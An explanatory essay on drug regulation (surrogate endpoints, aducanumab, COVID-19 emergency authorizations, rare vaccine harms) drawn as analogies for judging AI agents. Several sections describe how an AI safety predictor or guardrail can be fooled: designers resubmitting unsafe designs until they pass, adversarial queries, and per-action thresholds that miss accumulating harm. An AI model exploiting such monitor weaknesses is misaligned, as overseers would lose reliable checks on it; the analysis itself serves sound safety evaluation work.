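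A measure at level 3 should still have clinical evidence that it reflects the main way the disease harms patients, and that the treatment has no important harms the measure would miss. Statistical analysis should also be consistent with the prediction, and the improvement should be large and lasting. Accelerated approval accepts measures at this level, and many cancer drugs approved this way have not later shown clinical benefit.

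Fleming believes most measures that correlate with outcomes belong at level 4. He also notes that validating a surrogate takes more work than measuring a drug's clinical benefit directly, so validation is worthwhile only if researchers can reuse the surrogate for many similar drugs.

### Aducanumab

People with Alzheimer's disease have clumps, or plaques, of a protein called amyloid in their brains, and a long-standing theory is that these plaques start the damage. Biogen's drug aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that removes them. Biogen tested it in two nearly identical phase 3 trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE. Each enrolled more than 1,600 people with early Alzheimer's disease and assigned them to a low dose, a high dose or a placebo for 18 months. The main outcome was a direct measure of clinical benefit, an 18-point scale of memory and everyday functioning.

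In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. In October it announced that a larger data set gave different results. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined 22% less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose declined 2% more. Biogen's main explanation for the conflict was that more patients in EMERGE had received the full high dose for long enough. This was plausible, but Biogen arrived at it only after seeing the results.

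In November 2020, the FDA asked a committee of outside advisers whether EMERGE, taken without regard to ENGAGE, provided strong evidence that the drug worked. One adviser voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain. On whether EMERGE could serve as the primary evidence of effectiveness, ten voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. An FDA official told the committee that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy, so the advisers never voted on whether it was a good one.

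On 7 June 2021 the FDA gave aducanumab accelerated approval because it judged that removing amyloid plaque was reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit. Three of its advisers resigned in protest. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year. Scans had shown brain swelling or small bleeds in about 40% of patients on the high dose and about 10% on placebo, though most of those affected had no symptoms. The FDA gave Biogen roughly nine years to complete a confirmatory trial.

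Few patients took aducanumab, in part because Medicare would pay for it only within clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial, so that trial will not show whether the drug helped patients. Biogen said the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

The brain scans measured amyloid well, and the drug removed plaque in both trials, but patients declined more slowly in only one. Researchers therefore already had some direct evidence about whether the surrogate tracked the outcome for this drug, and that evidence was mixed. A surrogate is most useful before anyone has measured the outcome, but the FDA turned to amyloid after two large trials had measured clinical benefit, with conflicting results.

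Later evidence gives the surrogate more support. Lecanemab, another antibody that removes amyloid, slowed decline by 27% in a large trial, and the FDA gave it full approval in 2023. The difference was 0.45 points on the same scale, and experts disagree about whether patients would notice it. The result makes it more likely that aducanumab had some effect at the full dose. But the FDA did not have this result in 2021, so the original problem remains.

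### AI predictions as surrogates in drug trials

Some medical researchers now use an AI system's output as the surrogate endpoint, which is the closest existing practice to relying on a predictor's verdict. Sometimes the system only automates a measurement that doctors already accept. The FDA has cleared one such tool for trials, where it scores biopsies from people with a fatty liver disease. Its reliability depends mostly on how closely it matches expert readings. A system that forecasts a distant outcome from a test doctors do not normally use for that purpose raises much harder questions.

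Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, work out when such a forecast can reveal a treatment's effect. They start by training a model on people who never had the treatment, for example to predict heart failure from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. They then apply the model to ECGs that treated patients had before and after treatment. If X is an ECG and μ(X) is the predicted risk at a fixed future date, the estimated effect is:

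effect = average of [μ(X after) − μ(X before)]

The calculation gives the right answer if six assumptions hold. The treatment must be well defined, and the treated patients' ECGs must resemble some in the training data. Older ECGs must add nothing once the model has a recent one. The ECG from before treatment must be enough to predict what would have happened without treatment. The fifth assumption, comparability, is that untreated people in both groups have the same link between ECG and outcome. The sixth, surrogacy, is that treatment does not change that link, which is a version of Prentice's capture condition. Researchers cannot test these last two without real outcomes from treated patients.

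Dean and colleagues' simulations show that two models can predict outcomes equally well even though only one accurately estimates a treatment's effect. The simulated patients' outcomes depended on two hidden variables, and the treatment changed only one of them. One model received a blurred measurement of the treated variable and an exact measurement of the other, while a second model received the reverse. Both explained about 51% of the variation in outcomes, so overall accuracy would not have helped anyone choose between them. The true effect of the treatment, calculated from the simulation's equations, was about 0.66. The model with the blurred measurement of the treated variable underestimated it by 0.53, while the other was off by 0.01.

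The remedy is to collect a small number of real outcomes and measure how wrong the model is:

corrected effect = predicted effect + average error in treated patients − average error in untreated patients

In the bad case, Dean and colleagues corrected the estimate using real outcomes for 5% of the treated group, which reduced the bias from 0.53 to 0.03. The corrected estimate was also about 29% more precise, judged by the width of its error margins, than an estimate from those real outcomes alone. The AI predictions were useful because a sample of them had been checked against real outcomes.

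They also tried the method on records of women with breast cancer who had received anthracyclines or trastuzumab, two treatments known to raise the risk of heart failure. The raw AI predictions came closer to the real effect for anthracyclines, which damage the heart's structure, than for trastuzumab, which harms it by a different and often reversible mechanism. When the researchers corrected the model with real outcomes for half the patients, both estimates were consistent with a conventional analysis. That analysis was a statistical comparison of medical records, which is a weaker benchmark than a randomized trial, and only 195 patients were on trastuzumab.

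AI can also help people evaluate ordinary surrogates. *SurroPilot* (Li and Wei, 2026) describes a tool in which a language model cleans trial data, suggests variables and writes code, while an established statistical method does the analysis. The method looks for groups of patients in whom a surrogate works better or worse. Li and Wei warn that a surrogate can look sound on average and still perform poorly in one subgroup.

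### A favourable verdict as a surrogate

Prentice and Fleming did not write about AI predictors, so applying their ideas to verdicts is an inference from their work.

In an invented example, a company has 100 designs for an AI agent, of which 20 are safe. The predictor passes 90% of the safe designs and 10% of the unsafe ones. It therefore approves 18 safe designs and 8 unsafe ones, so 69% of the approved designs are safe.

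Now suppose the designers use the predictor as a guide. When it rejects a design, they change some details and resubmit it, until 40% of the unsafe designs pass.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe designs approved | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Unsafe designs approved | 8 of 80 | 32 of 80 |
| Share of approved designs that are safe | 69% | 36% |

This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. If each version of an unsafe design has an independent 10% chance of passing, 41% of unsafe designs will pass within five attempts. In practice the predictor's errors on similar designs would be correlated, so tuning might take more attempts, but designers who learned what the predictor tended to miss could succeed in fewer. Once more than 22.5% of the unsafe designs pass, most of the approved designs are unsafe.

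The share also depends on how many designs were safe to begin with. If only 5 of the 100 were safe, the predictor would approve about 4.5 safe designs and 9.5 unsafe ones even with no tuning, so only 32% of the approved designs would be safe. A company therefore cannot judge how far to trust an approval from the predictor's accuracy alone.

Prentice's capture condition explains what goes wrong with tuning. If the verdict were a good surrogate, knowing how a design was produced would add nothing to what people could infer about its safety from the verdict. But an approved design has a 69% chance of being safe if the designers did not tune it and 36% if they did. A company might validate the predictor on untuned designs, find that it was right nine times out of ten, and then rely on it for tuned designs, for which that is no longer true. Fleming warns against the same mistake when researchers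 carry a surrogate from one class of drugs to another.

His causal explanations also plausibly apply to a predictor's verdicts. A predictor might associate safety with tidy, well-documented code, which careful developers tend to write but which does not itself make an agent safe. Designers could then get a better verdict by improving the documentation. Or the company might ask only whether an agent would leak data, when the agent could also sabotage research. As with encainide, a change that fixes one problem might create another that nobody has thought to ask about.

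LawZero's training rules forbid developers to reward the predictor for the consequences of its answers, but they don't stop designers from selecting designs for favourable verdicts. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that defining harm precisely enough to withstand optimization would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human wishes. They argue that their safety theorem does not need a perfect definition because the definition affects only the guardrail and the analysis. But designers who tune against the guardrail would put the definition under that kind of optimization pressure. The 2026 argument also leaves out adversarial queries, which are questions written to trick the predictor.

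A company could borrow Dean and colleagues' correction and have independent reviewers examine a random sample of approved designs. Among 20 approved designs, the reviewers would expect to find about 14 safe before tuning and about 7 after. This would work only for dangers the reviewers could recognise.

### Small risks over many actions

A verdict may also concern a single action. Suppose each action of an agent has an independent chance of 1 in 100,000 of causing a harm that nobody notices at the time. In a million actions, the agent will cause ten such harms on average, and the chance that it causes at least one is:

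1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 ≈ 99.995%

Tests would probably miss the problem. Even if testers would recognise any harm they saw, the chance of seeing none in 10,000 test actions is about 90%. CAST could detect the danger of encainide and flecainide with about 750 patients in each group because the drugs killed so many people so quickly.

Bengio and colleagues deal with the difference between one action and many by setting two thresholds. They measure risk in log-odds. If p is the probability of a harmful event H, its log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), which rise as p rises. The per-query threshold, α, applies to each answer that the predictor is about to release:

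increase in risk = log-odds of H if the system releases the answer − log-odds of H if it withholds the answer

The guardrail withholds the answer if this increase is α or more, according to the predictor's own estimates, which may be wrong. The system-level threshold, A_safe, limits how much the log-odds of H may rise over the whole period in which the system is in use, compared with a system that never answers anything. Bengio and colleagues calculate this rise using the Bayesian posterior Pₙ, the ideal estimate that the predictor tries to approximate. They class a predictor as dangerous if the total increase exceeds A_safe.

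The two thresholds can give very different results. Suppose that in the invented example the harmful event H has a 1% chance of happening anyway, and α is 0.01. An action that adds an independent risk of 1 in 100,000 then raises the log-odds of H by about 0.001 at most, because the increase gets smaller as the existing risk grows, so the guardrail passes every action. After a million actions, H is almost certain and its log-odds have risen by about 14.6, even though the predictor's estimate for each action was right.

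Bengio and colleagues recognise that many acceptable releases could add up to a larger effect, so a low α does not guarantee that the total stays within A_safe. They require developers to check or assume that it does for each use of the system. They suggest dividing the total allowance among a limited number of releases or keeping a running budget, and leave the details to future work.

Dividing the allowance among actions would be hard if the agent took many of them. If the total limit were 0.1 and the agent took a million actions, each could raise the log-odds by only 0.0000001. The guardrail would then catch the harmful actions in the example, which raise the log-odds by far more. But the predictor would have to estimate tiny differences in risk very accurately. Otherwise, the guardrail would block nearly everything or let real dangers through.

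### What the safety theorem assumes

The main theorem puts an upper bound of C_bad × R_shell on the chance that training yields a dangerous predictor. Its proof takes only a few lines, so the result depends almost entirely on the assumptions that make the bound small and meaningful.

| Assumption | Support for it |
|---|---|
| Dangerous predictors are rare among untrained predictors with the same training loss | An argument that serious harm needs many coordinated errors, with no proof for any specific danger |
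| Training does not greatly increase their share | A formal requirement, which seems plausible because training gives no reward for consequences |
| Even an ideal predictor behind the guardrail would stay within A_safe | Developers must check or assume it for each use |
| Withholding an answer is the cautious choice | Reasonable for many questions, but an agent may need some other safe default |
| Nobody has engineered the prior or the data to steer the results | A condition on how developers build the system |

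The second assumption in the table relies on consequence invariance, the rule against rewarding the predictor for the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues give the rule a mathematical form. Roughly, if two futures are equally likely under the prior and share the same past, swapping them should make no difference to training. They show that a training objective that rewarded the predictor for bringing about one such future would break the rule. They have not yet worked out exactly how the mathematical rule relates to the practical ban on feedback from consequences, and they concede that testing from the outside whether a training process follows the rule would be difficult.

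In their separate argument for accuracy, Bengio and colleagues further assume that the predictor approaches Pₙ on the questions people ask in practice, and that it learns to treat a plain factual question as being about the world instead of about what people say. They say developers should test the assumptions about language in any real system, for example by checking whether the predictor answers paraphrases and translations consistently.

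The theorem also measures harm by Pₙ, not by what would happen in the world, so a predictor that faithfully copied a mistake in Pₙ would not count as dangerous for copying it. Biogen's scans had a similar limitation. They correctly showed that the plaque had gone, but not whether patients were better off. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough information to assess the relevant dangers.

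## Emergency use authorization in the COVID-19 pandemic

In March 2020 doctors were treating COVID-19 patients with drugs that nobody had properly tested against the disease. The FDA could give more patients access to such drugs through emergency use authorization, a power Congress created in 2004, mainly to prepare for biological, chemical and nuclear attacks. Over the following year the FDA used it for a malaria drug that did not help, a blood product that helped few of the patients who received it, and vaccines that prevented a great many deaths.

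### How an authorization starts and ends

The FDA's power to authorize products for emergency use comes from Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (U.S. Code, *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*). The process usually begins when a cabinet secretary determines that an emergency exists or could well arise, such as an attack or a disease outbreak that affects national security. The health secretary then issues a declaration, which can support the authorization of many products. The declaration for COVID-19 drugs and biological products dates from 27 March 2020, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *HHS* (2026). The FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine the next day.

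Before authorizing a product, the FDA consults the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the government's preparedness office, as far as time allows. It then decides whether the product "may be effective", using all the available evidence. This includes data from well-controlled trials only "if available", so the FDA can authorize a product that has no such data. The FDA's guidance for companies, *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017), lists animal and laboratory studies among the evidence the agency would consider. The FDA can also authorize a product when an approved alternative exists, if there is too little of the alternative to meet the need.

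Because the FDA must also weigh benefits against risks, it can ask for more evidence for some products than for others. Weak evidence might be enough for a drug for dying patients, but not for a vaccine that millions of healthy people will take. The FDA used this flexibility in 2020, when it required large trials from vaccine makers under the same law that had let it authorize hydroxychloroquine based on two small clinical reports.

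Each authorization comes with conditions. For an unapproved product, the FDA must, as far as practicable, see that doctors and patients learn what is known and unknown about it and that patients know they can refuse it. It must also arrange for someone to monitor and report harmful effects. The FDA may, but need not, limit who distributes the product and require the collection of data on safety and effectiveness. For an approved drug authorized for a new use, even the monitoring of harmful effects is optional. Under the U.S. Code, authorized use does not count as a clinical investigation, so many patients can take a drug under an EUA without anyone studying whether it works.

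An authorization has no fixed expiry date. The FDA must review each one periodically and may revoke it if the product no longer meets the criteria or if other circumstances make revocation appropriate to protect the public. After a year, the agency must explain to the sponsor what stands in the way of ordinary approval. After an authorization ends, patients who have already started an unapproved product can continue if their doctor thinks it necessary. The law leaves the agency's decisions on authorization to its discretion, so courts have little room to review them.

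The five cases below differ widely in how much the FDA knew at the start. Convalescent plasma is the antibody-rich part of blood from people who have recovered, and bamlanivimab is a single laboratory-made antibody.

| Product | Evidence at release | Pressure for release | Later evidence | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | Laboratory studies and two small clinical reports | The president's promotion and wide use by doctors | No reduction in deaths | Revoked after 79 days |
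| Convalescent plasma | A programme with no untreated comparison group | The president's claim that the FDA was stalling | No benefit for hospital patients overall | Narrowed after 5 months and again after 16 |
| Antibody tests | The makers' own checks | A severe shortage of tests | Many tests were inaccurate | FDA review required after 7 weeks |
| Bamlanivimab | A trial with about 450 outpatients | The president's promise of quick access | New variants resisted it | Revoked after 5 months |
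| Vaccines | Randomized trials with about 30,000 to 44,000 people each | The November election | Large benefit, with rare harms | Warnings added within months |

### Hydroxychloroquine

Hydroxychloroquine is a malaria drug that doctors also prescribe for lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. President Trump began promoting it for COVID-19 in March 2020. Law360's *Malaria Meds Don't Cure Virus, May Hinder Gilead Drug* (2020) notes that he had no evidence when he called it a "game changer". On 28 March, the FDA authorized the use of hydroxychloroquine and its close relative chloroquine from the national stockpile for hospital patients who could not join a trial.

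The request came from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a federal agency that funds and buys medical products for emergencies. Its director at the time, Rick Bright, alleged in a whistleblower complaint that health officials had pressed for much wider access and that he had resisted. The FDA (2020) gave a different account in its memorandum explaining why it later revoked the authorization, saying that doctors were already using the drugs so widely that supplies were running short for lupus patients and clinical trials.

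The memorandum also describes the evidence the agency had in March. The drugs had acted against the virus in laboratory dishes. A brief report on 100 patients in China described improvement with chloroquine compared with an unspecified control group. A French survey of 20 patients found that the amount of virus fell in those taking hydroxychloroquine, compared with a control group that was not randomized. The FDA reasoned from other viral illnesses that reducing the amount of virus might improve patients' health. It therefore accepted a surrogate (see the previous section) that had not been validated for COVID-19.

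The agency's own pharmacologists rechecked the laboratory argument and found that it failed. Published papers had compared the drug's high concentration in lung tissue with the concentration that stopped the virus in a dish. But the dish figure measured drug in the fluid around the cells, and most of the drug in the lung is not free in that fluid. At the authorized doses, the free concentration was far too low to stop the virus, and a high enough dose would have been toxic. The reviewers filed this analysis on 15 May, seven weeks after the authorization. It relied largely on papers the FDA had already used in March, so a slower review might have found the mistake before any patient received the drug.

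Hydroxychloroquine did not improve the surrogate measure, time to a negative test, either. In a randomized trial with 150 hospital patients in China, the typical patient tested negative after eight days with the drug and seven days without it.

The stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million seven-day courses by 22 May. Doctors who used them were supposed to report each patient's outcome, but by 26 May BARDA had outcomes for only 1,763 people. Nobody knew how many of the courses had reached patients. Of those 1,763 people, 31.7% had died. That figure is almost useless for judging the drug, because most of the patients were severely or critically ill and there was no comparison group.

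Reports of side effects had the same weakness. By 6 May the FDA had found 109 cases of serious heart problems among COVID-19 patients on either drug, and 25 of those patients had died. Most were taking another drug that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Only five of all the reports on the two drugs mentioned use under the EUA. The reviewers could not calculate a rate because they did not know how many people had taken the drugs.

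### What the RECOVERY trial did differently

RECOVERY, a trial run by the University of Oxford, began enrolling patients in British hospitals in March 2020, days before the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine. It was a platform trial, in which several treatments share a comparison group and investigators can add or drop treatments as results arrive. A computer randomly assigned each patient to usual care alone or usual care plus a treatment. The main outcome was death within 28 days.

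On 5 June 2020 the investigators announced that they had stopped giving hydroxychloroquine to new patients. The preliminary results that they sent to the FDA showed deaths among 25.7% of 1,542 patients on the drug and 23.5% of 3,132 patients without it. The FDA revoked the authorization ten days later. On 16 June the same trial reported that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. The investigators later published these final results:

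| Treatment | Patients on treatment | Patients on usual care | Deaths on treatment | Deaths on usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | 1,561 | 3,155 | 27.0% | 25.0% |
| Dexamethasone | 2,104 | 4,321 | 22.9% | 25.7% |
| Convalescent plasma | 5,795 | 5,763 | 24% | 24% |

Dexamethasone helped most among patients on ventilators, where 29.3% died with the drug and 41.4% without it.

The size of the trial mattered because differences of this kind are small. The uncertainty in the difference between two death rates, p₁ and p₂, depends on the number of patients in each group, n₁ and n₂:

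standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

For the preliminary hydroxychloroquine figures, the standard error is about 1.35 percentage points. The 95% range for the drug's effect therefore runs from about 0.4 points fewer deaths, or four patients saved per thousand, to 4.8 points more. With 75 patients in each group, as in the Chinese trial, the margin would have been about 14 points either way, too wide to rule out a large benefit or a large harm.

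RECOVERY reached this size within three months because its designers kept it simple. Hospital staff filled in a short online form and gave drugs that were already on the shelf, and the investigators could follow patients through national health records. Deaths were also common and came quickly, with about a quarter of the patients dying within four weeks. Britain's chief medical officers asked hospitals to enrol patients in trials and discouraged the use of unproven drugs outside them. In the United States, the authorization and ordinary prescribing gave doctors an easy alternative to a trial. The EUA instructed them to prefer a trial where one was available, but many hospitals had none.

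The open design's one weakness was that doctors and patients knew who was getting the drug. The FDA accepted the result anyway because a death is much harder to misjudge than a symptom. It also allowed other hydroxychloroquine trials to continue after the revocation, because an EUA requires stronger evidence of benefit than a trial does.

### Convalescent plasma

American doctors had been giving plasma to COVID-19 patients since April 2020 through an access programme led by the Mayo Clinic. More than 70,000 patients had received it by late August. The programme had no untreated comparison group, so the Mayo researchers compared patients by how early they received plasma and how many antibodies it contained. In an analysis of about 3,000 patients, 8.9% of those who received plasma with the most antibodies died within seven days, compared with 13.7% of those whose plasma had the fewest.

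The New York Times reported in mid-August that senior NIH scientists had urged the FDA to hold off on authorizing convalescent plasma because the evidence was too weak. On 22 August Trump accused the "deep state" at the FDA of delaying vaccine and treatment trials until after the election. The FDA authorized the treatment the next day, on the eve of the Republican convention, and its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, announced the decision beside the president.

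Hahn said at the announcement that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 patients with COVID-19. That figure was the relative difference between 8.9% and 13.7%. The absolute difference was about 5 patients in 100, and the comparison was between two kinds of plasma, not between plasma and no plasma. Hahn said the next day that the criticism of his remarks was entirely justified. A week later, an NIH expert panel concluded that there was not enough evidence to recommend for or against the treatment.

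The RECOVERY trial closed its convalescent plasma comparison on 15 January 2021. In each group, 24% of patients died, and the results were consistent with plasma preventing at most about 1.7 deaths per 100 patients. Three weeks later the FDA restricted the authorization to plasma with high antibody levels, mainly for patients early in their illness. In December 2021 it restricted the authorization further, to patients with weakened immune systems. By then another trial had suggested that plasma could help some patients. Among outpatients treated within days of falling ill, 2.9% of those given convalescent plasma were hospitalized, compared with 6.3% of those given ordinary plasma.

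In both cases, the FDA acted within weeks of RECOVERY's results, so most of the delay was the time the trial took. The agency had relied on a British trial it did not control to correct two of its own decisions.

A larger sample would not have fixed the Mayo comparison. In an invented example, a treatment has no effect, and 10% of moderately ill patients and 40% of severely ill patients die. Of the patients treated early, 70% are moderately ill and the rest are severely ill. Other patients are treated only after they get worse, so only half of the late group are moderately ill. The expected death rate is then 19% in the early group and 25% in the late group, however many patients are included.

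early: 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 19%

late: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%

Early treatment appears to cut deaths by 24%, even though it has no effect. With 100,000 patients instead of 1,000, the result would look more certain, but the error would remain. Researchers can adjust for differences they have recorded, as the Mayo team did, but not for what a doctor noticed at the bedside and never wrote down. Random assignment avoids this problem by making the groups alike, on average, in everything.

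Companies that release AI agents could repeat the mistake by counting successes. Managers would tend to give agents the tasks that looked easy, so a log of a million completed tasks would partly reflect those choices. A company could instead randomly assign eligible tasks to the agent or to staff from the first day, as RECOVERY did with patients and treatments, and have reviewers grade the results without knowing who did the work. RECOVERY could count deaths within 28 days, but a hidden flaw in software may go unnoticed for far longer.

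### Antibody tests

The FDA let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection, without authorizing most of them. On 16 March 2020, during a national shortage of COVID-19 tests, the agency announced that companies could sell antibody tests if they checked the accuracy themselves, notified the FDA and included a notice that it had not reviewed the test. Well over 100 reached the market within weeks. Some performed badly, and the FDA found sellers making false claims, including that the agency had approved their tests.

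On 4 May the FDA changed course and gave commercial manufacturers ten working days to apply for an EUA. It also recommended that tests detect at least 90% of people with past infections and give a correct negative result to at least 95% of everyone else. By then it had authorized about a dozen antibody tests. Two senior FDA officials wrote in 2021 that the March policy had been flawed.

Even a test that met the new minimum could mislead people. If 50 people in a group of 1,000 had been infected, the test would correctly identify 45 of them and wrongly flag about 48 of the other 950, so more than half of the positive results would be false. Someone who relied on a false positive might have visited an elderly relative, wrongly believing they were immune. For the same reason, a predictor's approval is weaker evidence that a design is safe when few designs are safe.

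For seven weeks, the only evidence for most of these tests came from the companies selling them. A developer would be in much the same position as the buyers of those tests if it relied on its own predictor to assess its own agent and nobody else repeated the assessment.

### Bamlanivimab

Eli Lilly's bamlanivimab attaches to the virus's spike protein and stops the virus from entering cells. After receiving a similar treatment for his own infection, Trump said in October 2020 that he had emergency authorizations "all set" for such drugs. The FDA authorized bamlanivimab on 9 November, six days after the election, for outpatients at high risk of severe illness. It did not authorize the drug for hospitalized patients, because a trial in that group had found no benefit.

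The evidence for bamlanivimab came from an early analysis of a randomized trial with about 450 outpatients. The main measure was the amount of virus on day 11, but by then most patients had cleared the virus with or without treatment. The FDA gave more weight to a secondary measure, hospitalizations and emergency room visits. Among high-risk patients, about 3% of those on bamlanivimab had one, compared with 10% on placebo. This was a direct sign of clinical benefit, though it rested on few events.

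New variants then emerged, and some resisted bamlanivimab in laboratory tests because their spike proteins had changed where the antibody attaches. The resistant variants made up about 5% of the viruses that US laboratories sequenced in mid-January 2021 and about 20% by mid-March. On 16 April, at Lilly's request, the FDA revoked the authorization for bamlanivimab used alone, and doctors moved to combinations of antibodies that still worked.

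The original trial result still accurately described how the drug performed against the viruses circulating in 2020, so re-examining the trial would not have exposed the problem. The FDA found it because laboratories were tracking the virus. A predictor's favourable verdict on an AI agent could go out of date in the same way if attackers learned new ways to trick the agent or its owner connected it to new tools. The owner would have to monitor the agent's surroundings as well as the agent, and ask for a new verdict when the surroundings changed.

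### The vaccines

The FDA faced a harder choice with vaccines than with treatments, because most people receiving a vaccine would be healthy. In June 2020 the agency said it expected a COVID-19 vaccine to prevent at least 50% of cases in a placebo-controlled trial, with a statistical margin that ruled out anything below 30%. The 30% limit made it unlikely that a weak vaccine would pass by chance. In October the FDA also required at least two months of follow-up after the last dose for half of the participants in the main trial before it would grant emergency authorization, since most reactions to vaccines begin within about six weeks.

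The two-month rule made an authorization before the election on 3 November practically impossible. The White House held up the guidance containing the rule for about two weeks. On 6 October the FDA published the conditions anyway in briefing papers for its advisers, and the White House then let the guidance through. Trump called the rules a "political hit job". Nine vaccine makers had pledged in September not to seek authorization without data from large trials, which left the president few ways to bypass the agency.

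Two of the trials reported results in November. Pfizer and BioNTech had enrolled about 43,500 people and Moderna about 30,400, and each trial gave half of its participants the vaccine and half a placebo. In the main analysis of the Pfizer trial, 8 vaccinated people and 162 people on placebo fell ill with COVID-19:

efficacy ≈ 1 − 8/162 ≈ 95%

In Moderna's trial, 11 people who got the vaccine and 185 who got the placebo developed COVID-19, an efficacy of about 94%. Both vaccines were well above the 50% minimum. The FDA's outside advisers voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that the benefits of Pfizer's vaccine outweighed its risks. The agency authorized it on 11 December, a day after the vote, and Moderna's a week later.

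Political pressure continued until the day of authorization. The Washington Post reported that the White House chief of staff, Mark Meadows, had told Hahn to authorize the Pfizer vaccine by the evening of 11 December or resign. Hahn disputed that account. Any such threat could have sped up the decision by a few hours at most, because the trial had finished and the advisers had voted. By contrast, the FDA had authorized hydroxychloroquine, which the president had promoted, without a completed trial.

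Authorizing the vaccines weakened the trials that supported their authorization. The FDA had warned that an EUA was not in itself a reason to end the blinded comparison, but participants on placebo now had good reason to want the vaccine. The companies offered it to them over the following months, and most accepted. This ended the placebo comparison, which had been the best source of information on how long protection lasted and on any harms that took longer to appear. The ddI programme had faced a similar problem with recruitment, but the vaccine companies had at least shown a clear short-term benefit first.

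### Rare harms and the rule of three

A trial with 20,000 vaccinated people can miss a serious harm entirely. Suppose the harm strikes each person with probability p. The chance that nobody in a group of n people suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

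When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no cases among 20,000 people, the rate could still be as high as 3/20,000, or about 1 in 6,700. If 200 million people then took the vaccine, as many as 30,000 could suffer the harm, a number still consistent with the trial's result.

The harms that doctors found after the vaccines' release were generally too rare for the trials to detect reliably. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which the FDA authorized in February 2021 after a trial with about 44,000 people, can cause dangerous blood clots with a low platelet count. The FDA and the CDC recommended pausing its use in April 2021, after six cases among about 6.8 million doses. Later counts put the rate at about 3.2 cases per million doses. A trial would have needed about 930,000 vaccinated people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

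One vaccinated man in the trial had developed such a clot, but one case was not enough to show whether the vaccine had caused it. The FDA allowed use of the vaccine to resume after ten days, with a warning. It restricted the vaccine in May 2022 and revoked the authorization in June 2023 at the company's request.

The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines can cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in young men after the second dose. CDC researchers found about 106 cases per million second doses of the Pfizer vaccine among boys aged 16 and 17, or roughly 1 in 9,400. By the rule of three, a trial would have needed about 28,000 vaccinated boys of that age to be likely to see a case. The Pfizer trial had at most a few hundred participants of either sex in the age group, so despite its large total enrollment, the investigators knew little about this subgroup.

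Most patients recovered quickly, and in June 2021 the FDA added a warning instead of withdrawing the vaccines. It judged that the benefit still outweighed the risk, but the margin was smaller for young men, and Finland stopped offering Moderna's vaccine to men under 30. Doctors found the harm because health systems in several countries recorded who had received a dose and who then fell ill. The FDA had lacked this information for hydroxychloroquine.

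The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that completes 20,000 test tasks without causing serious harm. The true rate of serious harm could still be 1 in 6,700, and an agent that did a million tasks a month at that rate would cause about 150 harmful events a month. The tests would provide even less evidence about unusual tasks, just as the vaccine trial provided less evidence about teenage boys.

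The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. Copies of one agent share the same flaws, so 20,000 similar tasks might provide much less evidence than 20,000 different patients.

### Where the authorizations stand

The FDA moved gradually from emergency permission to ordinary approval for the vaccines. It approved Pfizer's for people aged 16 and over in August 2021 and Moderna's for adults in January 2022. Novavax's received an EUA in July 2022 and approval in May 2025. The EUAs continued alongside these approvals to cover younger children and updated versions of the vaccines. They remained in effect after the federal public health emergency ended in May 2023 because that emergency and the declaration under Section 564 are separate legal acts.

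On 27 August 2025 the FDA revoked the EUAs for the Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax vaccines. It explained in *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products; Availability* (2025) that approved vaccines now existed for older people and those at high risk, that widespread immunity had reduced severe illness, and that its decision was not based on safety concerns. The agency relied on the broader clause about other circumstances, which does not require a finding that a product has failed, whereas it had concluded that hydroxychloroquine no longer met the legal criteria.

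The revocations changed who could easily get a vaccine. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, announced them together with new approvals for people at higher risk, and said that anyone could choose a vaccine after consulting a doctor (RAPS, 2025). According to KSL's *FDA approves updated COVID-19 vaccines*, the approvals for the 2026 season follow the same pattern, covering everyone aged 65 or over and younger people with a condition that raises their risk. The minimum age for people with such a condition is 6 months for Moderna's Spikevax, 5 years for Pfizer's vaccine, and 12 years for Novavax's and for Moderna's newer mNexspike. Healthy adults under 65 can still ask a doctor for a dose, but that use falls outside the approval.

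On 29 June 2026 the health secretary determined that the circumstances no longer justified the remaining COVID-19 authorizations. The declarations for tests, protective masks and other medical devices end on 26 December 2026, according to the Rural Health Information Hub (2026). The FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* page gives 29 June 2027 as the end date for the remaining drug and biological authorizations it lists. By then the March 2020 declaration will have been in force for more than seven years.

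## Confirmatory trials after accelerated approval

The FDA learned from a British trial, which it did not control, that hydroxychloroquine did not help COVID-19 patients. Accelerated approval is meant to avoid relying on outside trials by requiring a sponsor that sells a drug early to run the trial that tests whether patients benefit. Many of these trials have run late, and many have measured another surrogate endpoint instead of survival or quality of life.

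### What the sponsor owes

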